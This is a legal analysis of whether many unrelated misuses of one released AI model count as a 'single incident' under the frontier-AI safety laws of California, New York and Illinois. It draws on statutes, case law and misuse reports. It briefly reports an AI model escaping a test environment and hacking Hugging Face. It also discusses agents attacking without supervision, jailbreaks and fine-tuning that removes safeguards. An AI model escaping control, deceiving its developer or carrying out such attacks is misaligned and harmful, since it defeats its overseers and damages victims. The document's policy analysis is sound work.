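# Is repeated misuse of one released AI model a single incident or many under AI catastrophe laws?

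## What is being counted, and why is the answer disputed?

The frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess and report "catastrophic risk". Under all three laws, a risk is catastrophic only if "a single incident" could kill or seriously hurt 51 or more people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The phrase "a single incident" therefore determines which harms are added together. It is fairly easy to apply when one attack does all the damage, but much harder when many unconnected people misuse the same model, because none of the three legislatures defined "incident".

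Suppose a developer releases a model, and 200 people with no common plan, leader or agreement each use it to cause $8 million of damage. If the 200 misuses are one incident, its damage is $1.6 billion, well over the $1 billion threshold. If each misuse is a separate incident, each causes less than one per cent of the threshold amount, and no incident would reach the threshold however many more people did the same. If the losses are added together, the 126th user brings the total over the threshold, because the first 125 cause exactly $1 billion and the laws require more. The same applies to deaths, so sixty attackers who each kill one person cause either one incident with sixty deaths or sixty incidents with one death each.

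To leave only the number of incidents in doubt, we also assume that the model contributed materially to all 200 losses, that the losses are of property (which includes intangible property under all three laws), and that each misuse involved a kind of model conduct on the statutory list. That list includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, and escape from human control.

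### The three statutes

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report on the New York law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is the text that matters because it repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

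Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its main new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits begin on 1 January 2028.

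California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows the same definition in the California and New York acts, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to both. The counting problem is therefore the same in each state, but the answers could differ because a court in one state does not bind the courts of another, and each state has its own agency to receive reports.

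### Whom the laws bind, and what their terms mean

The laws regulate developers. The 200 users in the example owe nothing under them, whatever crimes they may have committed under other laws.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (a "foundation model" in the statutes) trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It has heavier duties, including writing, publishing and following a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in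 the state. SB 53 has no such express limit, so it may apply to developers outside California, Morrison Foerster suggests.

Deploying a model, or releasing it in everyday terms, means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both a chatbot that customers use over the internet and an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment.

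Catastrophic risk has the longest definition, and the dispute arises from its grammar. The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" harm above the threshold. That harm must be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and a list of model conduct follows. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough. Harm to people and damage to property are alternatives and are not added together, so 40 deaths with $900 million of damage meet neither threshold. The definition also excludes some sources of risk, including information a model provides, if that information is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

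A catastrophic risk is a possibility, and a developer has to judge it in advance. A critical safety incident is an event, and a developer has to report it to the state. The statutes recognise four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
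- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer, outside a test designed to bring them out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the 200-user case, all the damage is to property. It therefore can't be reported as stolen weights or loss of control, since both require death or injury, and no model in the case deceives its developer. The only remaining ground for reporting is harm from a catastrophic risk, and a risk is catastrophic only if the potential harm arises from a single incident. So whether a developer that learns of $1.6 billion in losses, all traceable in part to its model, has anything to report depends on whether the misuse counts as one incident or many.

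### A word without a definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a plain-text copy of the California act in an archive of AI laws, gives twelve definitions in section 22757.11. Section 1420 of the New York act has sixteen, and Section 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has fifteen. The drafters defined "affiliate", "property" and "model weight", but none of the lists includes "incident", "single incident" or "arising from". A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 repeats the phrase "single incident" in its summary of the bill.

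The defined term "critical safety incident" does not help either. Two of its four branches, the one for harm from a catastrophic risk and the one for deceptive models, depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which depends in turn on the meaning of "single incident". Using them to interpret "single incident" would therefore be circular. The other two branches use neither term. In any case, the four branches describe types of event and give no method for deciding whether two events of the same type count as one incident or two.

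How many incidents occurred is also a separate question from who is to blame. New York's act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer in the 200-user case would surely argue this. Even if a court agreed and put all the blame on the attackers, it would still have to decide whether they had caused one incident or 200.

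### Guidance from agencies and courts

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports. Its public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the reporting portal, names the types of report and reproduces parts of the act, but it does not define an incident or give a rule for counting incidents. The act's reporting section allows Cal OES to adopt regulations, but their purpose is to designate federal reporting standards that a developer may follow instead of the state's.

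Another California agency, the Department of Technology, does have to recommend whether to update some of the law's definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists only three terms for this review: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. All three determine who the law covers. The legislature did not ask the department to review "catastrophic risk", so the yearly review will not cover the phrase "single incident" in that definition unless the department goes beyond its instructions.

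California's implementation is still unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that how the state carries out the law will have effects well beyond California. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, but these would not by themselves settle how to read the existing law. The recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

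Complaints about the reach of SB 53 have so far concerned gaps other than how to count incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. OpenAI then asked California to amend the act to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

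An official answer could come most easily from New York. Section 1429 of its act authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and a rule on what counts as one incident would seem to fit comfortably within that power. DIGIT has already opened a portal where large developers must register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* also describes departmental guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risk assessments, and an AI enforcement unit that the state's attorney general announced on 17 November 2026, but neither the deadlines nor the creation of the unit establishes how developers should count incidents. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency is responsible. Its first report on the incidents it has reviewed, with any recommended updates to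 the act, is due by 1 January 2029.

Neither Morrison Foerster nor Davis Wright Tremaine cites a court ruling on the phrase in its comparison of the laws. That is unsurprising, because as of December 2026 two of the acts have yet to take effect and the other is less than a year old. The New York and Illinois acts also create no private right of action, so the victims of the 200 attackers could not bring the question before a judge by suing for a violation of either act. It would have to arise in a case brought by the attorney general, most likely over a report that a developer failed to make.

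### Three ways of counting

The definition of catastrophic risk mentions something the developer does, such as deploying the model, and something the model does, which must be on the list. Often an attacker also uses the model to cause the harm, but the definition does not mention attackers. The developer's act, the model's act, or the attacker can each be the unit that is counted, which gives three readings.

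On the *release-as-cause reading*, all the harm caused by one decision to release a model belongs to one incident, because that decision gave every attacker the same capability, even if the attackers were strangers to each other. The 200-user case is then one incident with $1.6 billion in harm.

On the *per-attacker reading*, each unrelated actor's misuse is a separate incident and must reach the threshold on its own. Misuse by several people could count together if they were carrying out a common plan, but not just because they chose the same model. The case is then 200 incidents of $8 million each.

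On the *act-of-assistance reading*, each act of help by the model, such as helping someone make a weapon, is one incident, however many people later use that help. If each of the 200 users gets help in a separate conversation, there are 200 incidents, as on the per-attacker reading. If one user gets a working method from the model and posts it online, and the other 199 follow it, there is one incident of $1.6 billion, whereas there would still be 200 incidents on the per-attacker reading.

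## Which kinds of repeated misuse does the definition cover?

The question of one incident or many arises only for misuse that involves model conduct on the statutory list. AGORA's copy of the California act lists three kinds of conduct:

- "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
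- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition leaves out most hacking and fraud in which a person directs the model. A criminal who has a model write malware and then runs the malware himself has misused the model, but the model has done nothing on the list. The counting problem therefore arises mainly when many people get help with weapons of mass destruction from the same model, or when many people launch AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) that attack or steal without supervision.

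### Help with weapons

The word "assistance" implies that someone else is making or releasing the weapon, so this part of the list is mainly about misuse by people. It applies however closely they supervise the model. None of the acts defines "expert-level", but the term seems to describe the quality of the help. If so, it applies whether the user is a beginner or a professional virologist.

Conventional weapons are not on the list. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases in which people used the company's Claude models for work connected with such weapons. In one, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. If a later rocket with an ordinary warhead killed 100 people, Claude's help would still fall outside the list.

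Another group, in Russia, was developing a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision. Claude helped to write the software, but the drones were to use a small language model of their own. This would not count as unsupervised killing under the list, which requires the frontier model itself to engage in the killing.

If one person uses a model's help to make one weapon that kills 60 people, there is little to argue about. The case is harder if 60 people each get similar help and each kill one person. The developer could also argue that a poison meant for a single victim is not a "chemical weapon", a term that none of the acts defines. The question of whether repeated misuse is one incident or many would arise most clearly from several small attacks, each causing perhaps ten or twenty serious injuries, with agents that anyone would call weapons.

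### Attacks and crimes without supervision

The limit on human supervision applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four named crimes. The laws require the absence of any meaningful human oversight but do not specify whose, so an attacker's own supervision of the model seems to count. Suppose two thieves use the same model to steal the same amount, but one approves every step while the other gives a single instruction and leaves the model unsupervised. Oddly, only the second theft is on the list.

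The California legislature's findings are a weak basis for ignoring an express limit in the definition, because findings explain why a legislature acted. They do give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example of catastrophic risk without mentioning supervision, which could support a broader reading.

The difficult cases fall between those of the two thieves, because people usually choose the targets and collect the proceeds even when an agent does everything else. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes one such case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. People gave Claude strategic direction and directed the final removal of data, but Claude worked through several stages in between on its own. A court that looked at each stage separately, rather than at the whole campaign, would find long stretches without the human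 direction present at the start and end.

The list seems more likely to include an agent that a person launches and leaves alone, but no court has confirmed this. A developer would say that choosing the target and reviewing the results is meaningful oversight. But choosing a target happens before the attack and is not supervision of it. If choosing a target were enough to take an attack off the list, this part of the definition would cover almost nothing except agents that nobody had told to attack, and many of those would be evading control anyway.

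The supervision limit can determine whether misuse meets the damage threshold, however the incidents are counted. Suppose that 120 of the 200 users who each cause $8 million of damage direct the model step by step. If only losses from listed conduct count, the other 80 users have caused $640 million, which is below the threshold even if all their misuse is one incident.

### Is fraud on the list?

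The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed names murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois act includes fraud among the crimes, though the act's text does not. Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), leaves fraud out and treats the Illinois definition as consistent with the other two.

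The difference is smaller than it looks, because theft by false pretense broadly means getting someone's property by lying to them. A romance scam that ends in a bank transfer would usually qualify, but making a false identity document would not, at least until someone used it to take property.

Whether the definition covers a fraud depends more on whether a human supervised the model than on what the fraud is called. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance-scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and services that supply synthetic identities among its fraud cases. The bot could fall within the definition's list if it persuaded victims to hand over money without human supervision. A scammer who has a model draft messages and then decides which to send is supervising it. The identity services fit the list even less well, because their customers commit the fraud later.

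The same reasoning applies to a ransomware case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), where a criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware. A seller like this could supply many buyers who have never met, which would make the case a good test of the act-of-assistance reading. But the model only helped to make the ransomware. If the buyers carry out the attacks themselves, the model has done nothing on the list, so the number of incidents doesn't matter.

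### Does a jailbreak count as evading control?

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. If every jailbreak counted as the model "evading the control" of its developer, the list would cover much of the misuse that the supervision limit excludes.

This reading has some merit. Safeguards are one of the main ways a developer controls a model that customers use. Because the wording is "developer *or* user", a model could evade the developer's control while doing exactly what the user wants.

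However, in a jailbreak the user evades the safeguards, and the model only responds to the input. The broad reading would also make the supervision limit nearly pointless. A cyberattack that a person directed from start to finish would not be covered as a cyberattack, but it would be covered if the attacker used a jailbreak. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. The broad reading fits open-weight models especially badly, because their developers give up control over each copy when they publish the parameters.

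Evading control is therefore more likely to cover malfunctions than misuse. The same fault could let many agents escape their users' control, and someone would then have to decide how many incidents had occurred. The per-attacker reading would not help, because there would be no attackers to count.

### What the exclusions remove

The definition excludes three sources of risk, so some misuse on the list does not count. The exclusion for lawful federal government activity has little to do with private misuse, but the other two could reduce how much harm can be added together.

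The exclusion for publicly accessible information mainly affects help with weapons. A developer could rely on it if its model repeated the contents of a published paper. It would be harder to rely on if the model worked out why one user's attempt failed, because no publication would contain an answer that specific.

The exclusion applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer. The exclusion also doesn't seem to protect a developer whose model acts as an agent, even if the method is well known, because breaking into a computer, for example, is more than giving out information.

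The final exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Since the main definition already requires a material contribution, this may only confirm that a developer is not responsible for all the software its model is used with. The exclusion could still matter in practice, because several attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report ran Claude inside attack software that anyone can download, and a developer might argue that the software caused the harm.

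Anthropic's findings support both sides of that argument. None of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, which suggests that attackers could have done much of this without Claude. But one person or a small group did work that used to require a team. If the attacks would have been too expensive or slow without the model, its contribution looks material even though the methods were old.

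These exclusions apply to each misuse separately. Suppose sixty people each kill one person with a chemical weapon, using a model's help, and fifteen of them get only information from the model that they could have found in a library. The other 45 deaths are below the threshold, so the developer would not need to argue about the number of incidents.

New York's act also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. If a series of attacks reduced the victims' market value by $3 billion and caused $200 million of other damage, only the $200 million would count.

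### How known misuse is distributed

Anthropic published a threat report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what serious misuse looks like but are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. The table below sorts some of them, on the assumption that the Claude models involved were large enough to be frontier models.

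| Case in Anthropic's 2026 report | Who took part | Scale | Is the conduct on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with links to Russia | One group | More than 20 target organisations | Mostly not, because a person made each targeting decision |
| Data theft and extortion by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Several operators | About 200 organisations through one supplier | Probably, where agents worked alone |
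| Attacks on European political organisations | One person | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Probably, where agents worked alone |
| Attacks on AI companies | One criminal actor | About 30 companies in four days | Probably, where agents worked alone |
| Espionage by Chinese-speaking operators | One team | About 50 target organisations | Partly, because people took part in the break-ins |
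| Biological research | Five cases | Dozens of researchers on one platform | Only if the research was for a weapon |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | One subscriber | About 25 million SIM cards | No |
| Fake news websites | One advertising agency | About 70 sites | No |

The "probably" entries depend on how a court reads the supervision limit. Anthropic says parts of these operations ran for hours or days with "minimal human input or supervision", which is close to, but not the same as, the statutory wording. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also says a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the limit leaves out some of the worst cases.

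Most of these cases look different from the 200-user example, in which many attackers each harm someone and share only a model. In the ShinyHunters case, a small number of attackers harmed about 200 organisations by breaking into one company that served them all. The release-as-cause reading would treat those losses as part of one incident, and the per-attacker reading could too, because the same operation caused them. A court would not have to choose between the two readings in a case like this.

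Adding up losses across the cases would require making that choice. Anthropic found no connection between the cyber operations it describes, apart from some broad trends. The operators had different aims and worked from different countries. The per-attacker reading would count the losses each operator caused separately, while the release-as-cause reading could combine the losses caused by everyone who used the same released model.

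The people involved in a single case can also be loosely connected. The ShinyHunters affiliates had their own tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation. In some influence campaigns, the people who produced the content shared a central set of instructions and did not need to know each other.

The report's biological cases come closest to repeated help with weapons. One platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Some of their work could lead to vaccines or to more dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic does not claim the researchers intended any harm. Help with such work is on the list only if it is help with creating a weapon, and it may be impossible to tell from the conversations whether it is.

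The same platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. If a service like this led to attacks, different attackers might have used different companies' models. Each developer has to assess the risk from its own models, so it could not simply compare the total harm with the threshold. Any national figure for losses from AI-related fraud would have the same problem.

### Harm that the threshold does not measure

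The definition would not cover any of the harm from the surveillance system in Mali, even though the system targeted all three of the country's national mobile operators. Surveillance is not on the definition's list, and being watched is neither a serious injury nor a loss of property. Fake news sites are outside the definition for similar reasons. If a thousand unrelated users each built a surveillance tool with the same model, the definition would exclude the harm whether it was counted as one incident or a thousand.

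Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, would probably be outside the definition too, because making such an image is not on the list. That would hold even if severe psychological harm counted as a "serious injury", which someone might argue because the acts leave that term undefined and use the narrower phrase "bodily injury" elsewhere.

It is less clear whether the definition covers data theft. The ShinyHunters affiliates gained access to systems that held tens of millions of airline passenger records. Property includes intangible property, but a company whose data has been copied still has the data, and it is unclear how much of the cost of handling a breach counts as "damage to, or loss of, property". A court could agree that thousands of thefts were one incident and still find that the property loss was small.

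### How close does misuse come to the threshold?

Guru and colleagues give a broader picture than the selected case studies. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts whose activity they did not know in enough detail. Some of the 832 accounts may have belonged to the same or related people. In a separate surveillance case, Anthropic traced 16 accounts to two linked Iranian units.

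About 69 per cent of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, such as malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move through a network after breaking in. This suggests that people still did much of the attacking themselves, which would put that attacking outside the definition. This may be changing, since the share of accounts the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

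These counts do not include losses. If all 832 accounts counted towards one incident, an average loss of just over $1.2 million per account would bring the total past $1 billion. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report hoped to get more than that for a single victim's data, between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. If only the 54 accounts counted, as a rough stand-in for attacks in which the model itself took part, the average would have to be about $18.5 million.

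## Does the wording make the release the incident, or each attack?

If misuse involves conduct on the statutory list, a court must still decide how many incidents it amounts to. California's definition of catastrophic risk connects the developer's act, the harm, the "single incident" and the model's listed conduct in one long sentence.

The release-as-cause reading relies mostly on the developer's act, and the act-of-assistance reading relies on the model's conduct. The per-attacker reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "incident", because the sentence doesn't mention attackers.

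Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, regard it as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model. They also note that the European Union's AI Act, like SB 53 and the New York act, does not define the general term "incident".

### Do deaths have to come from a single incident?

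The sentence refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "or" more than $1 billion in property damage "arising from a single incident". Neither the bill that the California Legislature passed nor the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has a comma before "arising". Under the last antecedent rule, courts often apply a qualifying phrase only to the words just before it. Here, that would limit "single incident" to property damage, so sixty attackers who each killed one person would meet the threshold even if each attack counted as a separate incident.

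But this interpretation would have strange results. The list of model conduct modifies "single incident", so if those words applied only to property damage, the list would too. Any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would then be enough, including deaths from bad medical advice, and the item on nuclear weapons would matter only for the property they destroyed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, applies the single-incident limit to both kinds of harm, and a court would very probably do the same.

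### The argument from the developer's act

One argument for the release-as-cause reading is that the definition requires the developer's act to contribute to the harm but doesn't require the developer to have dealt with any particular attacker. In the 200-user case, the developer made one decision to release the model, and that decision contributed to all 200 losses. If the definition is meant to measure the harm a developer's decision could lead to, it seems odd to count the losses separately for each user who misused the model.

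The reply is that one act can contribute to many incidents. A badly designed road junction might contribute to forty crashes over ten years, but they would still be separate crashes. The definition requires a single incident as well as a material contribution from the developer, so proving the contribution does not prove that there was only one incident.

The definition also doesn't single out deployment among the developer's acts, since it lists "development" and "storage" before it. If one decision to deploy a model made all later harm one incident, one decision to develop it should have the same effect. A developer that built five products from one trained model would then have to add up the harm from all five. The release-as-cause reading starts counting at the release, but the definition contains no reason to start there rather than earlier.

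### How broadly do courts read "arising from"?

Supporters of the release-as-cause reading could also rely on the words "arising from", which California courts usually interpret broadly in insurance cases. In the leading example, *Acceptance Ins. Co. v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), an electrical contractor's employee was working on a theatre roof when a defective hatch fell and severed his finger. The contractor had never worked on the hatch, and the employee was on his way to drive his wife to the airport. The California Court of Appeal still held that the theatre owner's liability arose out of the contractor's work, because the phrase requires "only a minimal causal connection or incidental relationship".

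The Ninth Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court applying California law, read "arising out of" just as broadly in a clause that excluded insurance coverage. It accepted "flowing from" and "having a connection with" as equivalents. The law firm Fennemore describes another insurance case, in which a court held that "arising out of" does not mean "during", so liability could arise out of building work even though nobody owned the homes until the work was over. By the same logic, a theft in December could easily arise out of a model's release in March.

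Courts sometimes read the phrase more narrowly. In *California Auto. Ins. Co. v. Hogan*, a dispute about an uninsured car, the California Court of Appeal required the use of the car to be a predominating cause of the injury or a substantial factor in it. It was not enough that the injury would not have happened without the car. This stricter test might not weaken the release-as-cause reading much, since SB 53 already requires a material contribution.

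A more serious difficulty comes from *Park v. Board of Trustees of the California State University* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of California interpreted a statute that lets defendants ask a court to strike out claims "arising from" their protected speech. A professor sued his university, alleging that it denied him tenure because of his national origin. The university argued that the claim arose from the discussions that led to its decision. The court held that the claim arose from the denial of tenure, and that the discussions were only a step towards it. A developer could similarly argue that the release was a step towards each attack, and that the harm arose from the attack.

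*Park* shows that the broad insurance meaning does not automatically apply to statutes. It is not a close match for SB 53, though, because it concerned the origin of a legal claim rather than the origin of harm. The court also wanted to avoid protecting employers from discrimination suits just because they had discussed their decisions before acting.

Even the broadest meaning of "arising from" would not settle the number of incidents. In *Syufy*, the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether one injury was connected with one job, not how many accidents had happened. "Arising from" describes the link between the harm and the incident, and however loose that link is, the harm must still arise from a single incident. The Supreme Court of California held in *State Farm v. Partridge* that one accident can result from two causes at once, one connected with a car and one not. If the same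 is true under SB 53, each loss could arise from both the release and the attack, and the phrase would not show which of them was the incident.

### Do the findings help?

The legislature's findings at the start of the act say that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care in their development and deployment of frontier models" that is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This gives some support to reading the release as the cause, since the scale of the risk from a release naturally includes everything people might do with the model.

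However, the same sentence begins with the legislature's intention to create more transparency, and it does not mention incidents. Two other findings do, and one describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. This weighs against treating the release as the incident, because it suggests that incidents usually happen after deployment. A supporter of the release-as-cause reading could accept this and say that the incident is all the misuse that follows a release, not the release itself. That version is better, but its supporter would still have to explain why the misuse forms one incident.

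### The argument from separate places in the sentence

In the definition, the deployment contributes to the harm, and the harm arises from the incident. If the deployment were itself the incident, the definition would describe a risk that a deployment will contribute to harm arising from that same deployment, and the contribution requirement would add almost nothing.

The incident must also be one "involving a frontier model doing" something on the list. Releasing a model is not on the list, and it is something the developer does rather than the model. The definition therefore seems to refer to an event in which the model acts, such as an attack by an agent or help with a weapon.

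The best reply is that one incident can involve many acts. "Involving" is loose, and "any of the following" lets one incident include several of the listed acts. A long campaign in which an agent breaks into 50 companies could be one incident, so the definition cannot require a separate incident for each act. But such a campaign has a common plan and usually a common operator. The 200 users share only the model, and nothing in the definition makes that enough.

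### What would "single" exclude?

If all misuse of a released model were one incident, the word "single" would exclude very little. The 200 losses would count together, along with every later loss from the same release, no matter who caused it or how many years had passed.

"Single" would not be entirely redundant on the release-as-cause reading, because it could still prevent people from adding together harm from different models. The definition already refers to "a frontier model", but lawyers commonly read singular words in statutes as including the plural, so "single" might still be useful.

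The same convention better supports the per-attacker reading. If the legislature had written "an incident", a court might have taken that to include several. The most obvious reason to write "a single incident" instead is to stop people from adding incidents together.

The definition of "deploy" provides another, weaker argument against the release-as-cause reading. It says that deploying a model means making it available "to a third party". Taken literally, this means that a company selling access to 200 customers deploys its model 200 times, so no single release connects their misuse. A court would probably not read the definition so literally, because other parts of the act treat deployment as something that normally happens once for each model. They refer to "the decision to deploy a frontier model" and require the developer to publish a "release date".

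### Dates, discovery and several models

The state's system for reporting critical safety incidents must collect "the date" of each incident, according to AGORA's copy of the act. An attack happens on one date or over a short range of dates, whereas misuse by 200 strangers could continue for years. The release also has a date, but the act calls it the "release date" and requires the developer to publish it in a different document. A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, a word that doesn't fit the developer's own release.

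These points are weaker than they look, because the date and the deadline apply to critical safety incidents. The relevant kind of critical safety incident is the harm from a catastrophic risk materialising, which need not be the same as the "single incident" in the definition of that risk. A developer could therefore report the date on which the total harm passed the threshold. In the 200-user case, that would be the date of the 126th user's misuse, and the developer would have 15 days from discovering it to report it.

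The reporting rules also allow for incidents that develop over time. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, and it must warn the authorities within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident "poses an imminent risk" of death or serious physical injury. An incident that poses a future risk may still be going on. However, a single attacker can cause a long incident, so these rules do not show that attacks by unrelated people can count as a single incident.

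Another clause requires developers to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If each incident were the release of one model, no incident could pertain to two. The clause is consistent with the per-attacker reading, since one criminal might use two models in the same attack.

The words "one or more" could still fit the release-as-cause reading, because a developer might release several models on the same day through one decision, and that decision could be the source of a single incident. The clause also covers thefts of model weights, and the legislature may have written "one or more" because a thief could easily steal the weights of several models at once. The clause is therefore only modest evidence about how to count misuse.

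### One answer and twenty groups

The item on weapons is the strongest textual support for the act-of-assistance reading. Under that item, the model must provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. If the incident is the event in which the model provides this assistance, the number of people who later use it should not matter.

Suppose a model gives one user working instructions for a chemical weapon, and the user posts them online. Twenty unconnected groups follow the instructions, and each seriously injures three people. The total is 60 injuries, and the threshold is more than 50. In a second case, twenty groups each get the same help in a separate conversation with the model and cause the same injuries. In a third, one group has twenty conversations with the model and then injures 60 people in one attack.

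| Case | Release-as-cause reading | Per-attacker reading | Act-of-assistance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer posted online, twenty groups | One incident, 60 injuries | Twenty incidents, 3 injuries each | One incident, 60 injuries |
| Twenty conversations, twenty groups | One incident, 60 injuries | Twenty incidents, 3 injuries each | Twenty incidents, 3 injuries each |
| Twenty conversations, one group, one attack | One incident, 60 injuries | One incident, 60 injuries | Up to twenty incidents, each linked to the same 60 injuries |

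The last result does not let the developer avoid the threshold, though it looks strange. If harm can have more than one cause, as it did in *Partridge*, all 60 injuries can arise from each answer that materially contributed to the attack, so one such answer is enough to meet the threshold.

The difference between the first two cases is harder to defend. The groups do the same things and injure the same number of people in both cases, but the act-of-assistance reading gives opposite results depending on how the groups got the instructions. The result would also change if the first user posted a jailbreak online instead of the instructions, because each group would have to use it in its own conversation and there would be twenty incidents again.

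The act-of-assistance reading also faces a textual objection. The incident must *involve* a model providing assistance, but it need not consist of the assistance. In ordinary English, a poisoning planned with a model's help is itself the incident, and it involves that help. The item also refers to assistance with "a" weapon. Twenty groups make at least twenty weapons, so a court could find twenty instances of assistance even if the model gave only one answer. A supporter of the reading would reply that the singular can include the plural here too.

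A court would probably not apply the exclusion for publicly accessible information just because a user posted the model's answer online, at least not to that original answer. The developer could argue that anyone can now find the instructions without using its model. But the exclusion applies only to information that is "otherwise" accessible from a source other than a foundation model, and the instructions are on the website only because the user copied them from the model.

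The act-of-assistance reading works differently for cyberattacks and crimes without human supervision, where the model itself carries out the harmful act. The definition refers to the model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can include a series of connected actions. If one agent steals from 200 companies during the same operation, the thefts would probably be one incident under both the act-of-assistance and per-attacker readings. The two readings could still differ if one criminal started 200 separate agents, because there would be one attacker but arguably 200 instances of model conduct. If these counted as 200 incidents, whether the harm reached the threshold would depend on the criminal's choice of software, which is a good reason to look at the whole operation.

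### Copies and modified versions

An open-weight model may exist in thousands of copies on computers the developer does not control, and whether each copy is a separate "frontier model" is not obvious. The act generally uses "model" to mean the system a developer trains and releases. A model has one release date and one set of supported languages under the transparency rules, and deploying it includes making it available for copying. Unmodified copies are therefore probably all the same frontier model.

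This removes one objection to adding their harm together, but it does not show that the harm arose from one incident. Two crashes involving the same model of car are still two crashes. The word "doing" also fits a particular copy better than the model in general, because a copy on someone's computer carries out the attack.

People can also modify the copies, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further) to remove their safeguards. A modified copy is probably still a frontier model, because the original training used more than the required amount of computing power. But the person who modifies it does not become a frontier developer unless they also used, or intended to use, that much computing power. In most cases, the only frontier developer would be the company that released the original.

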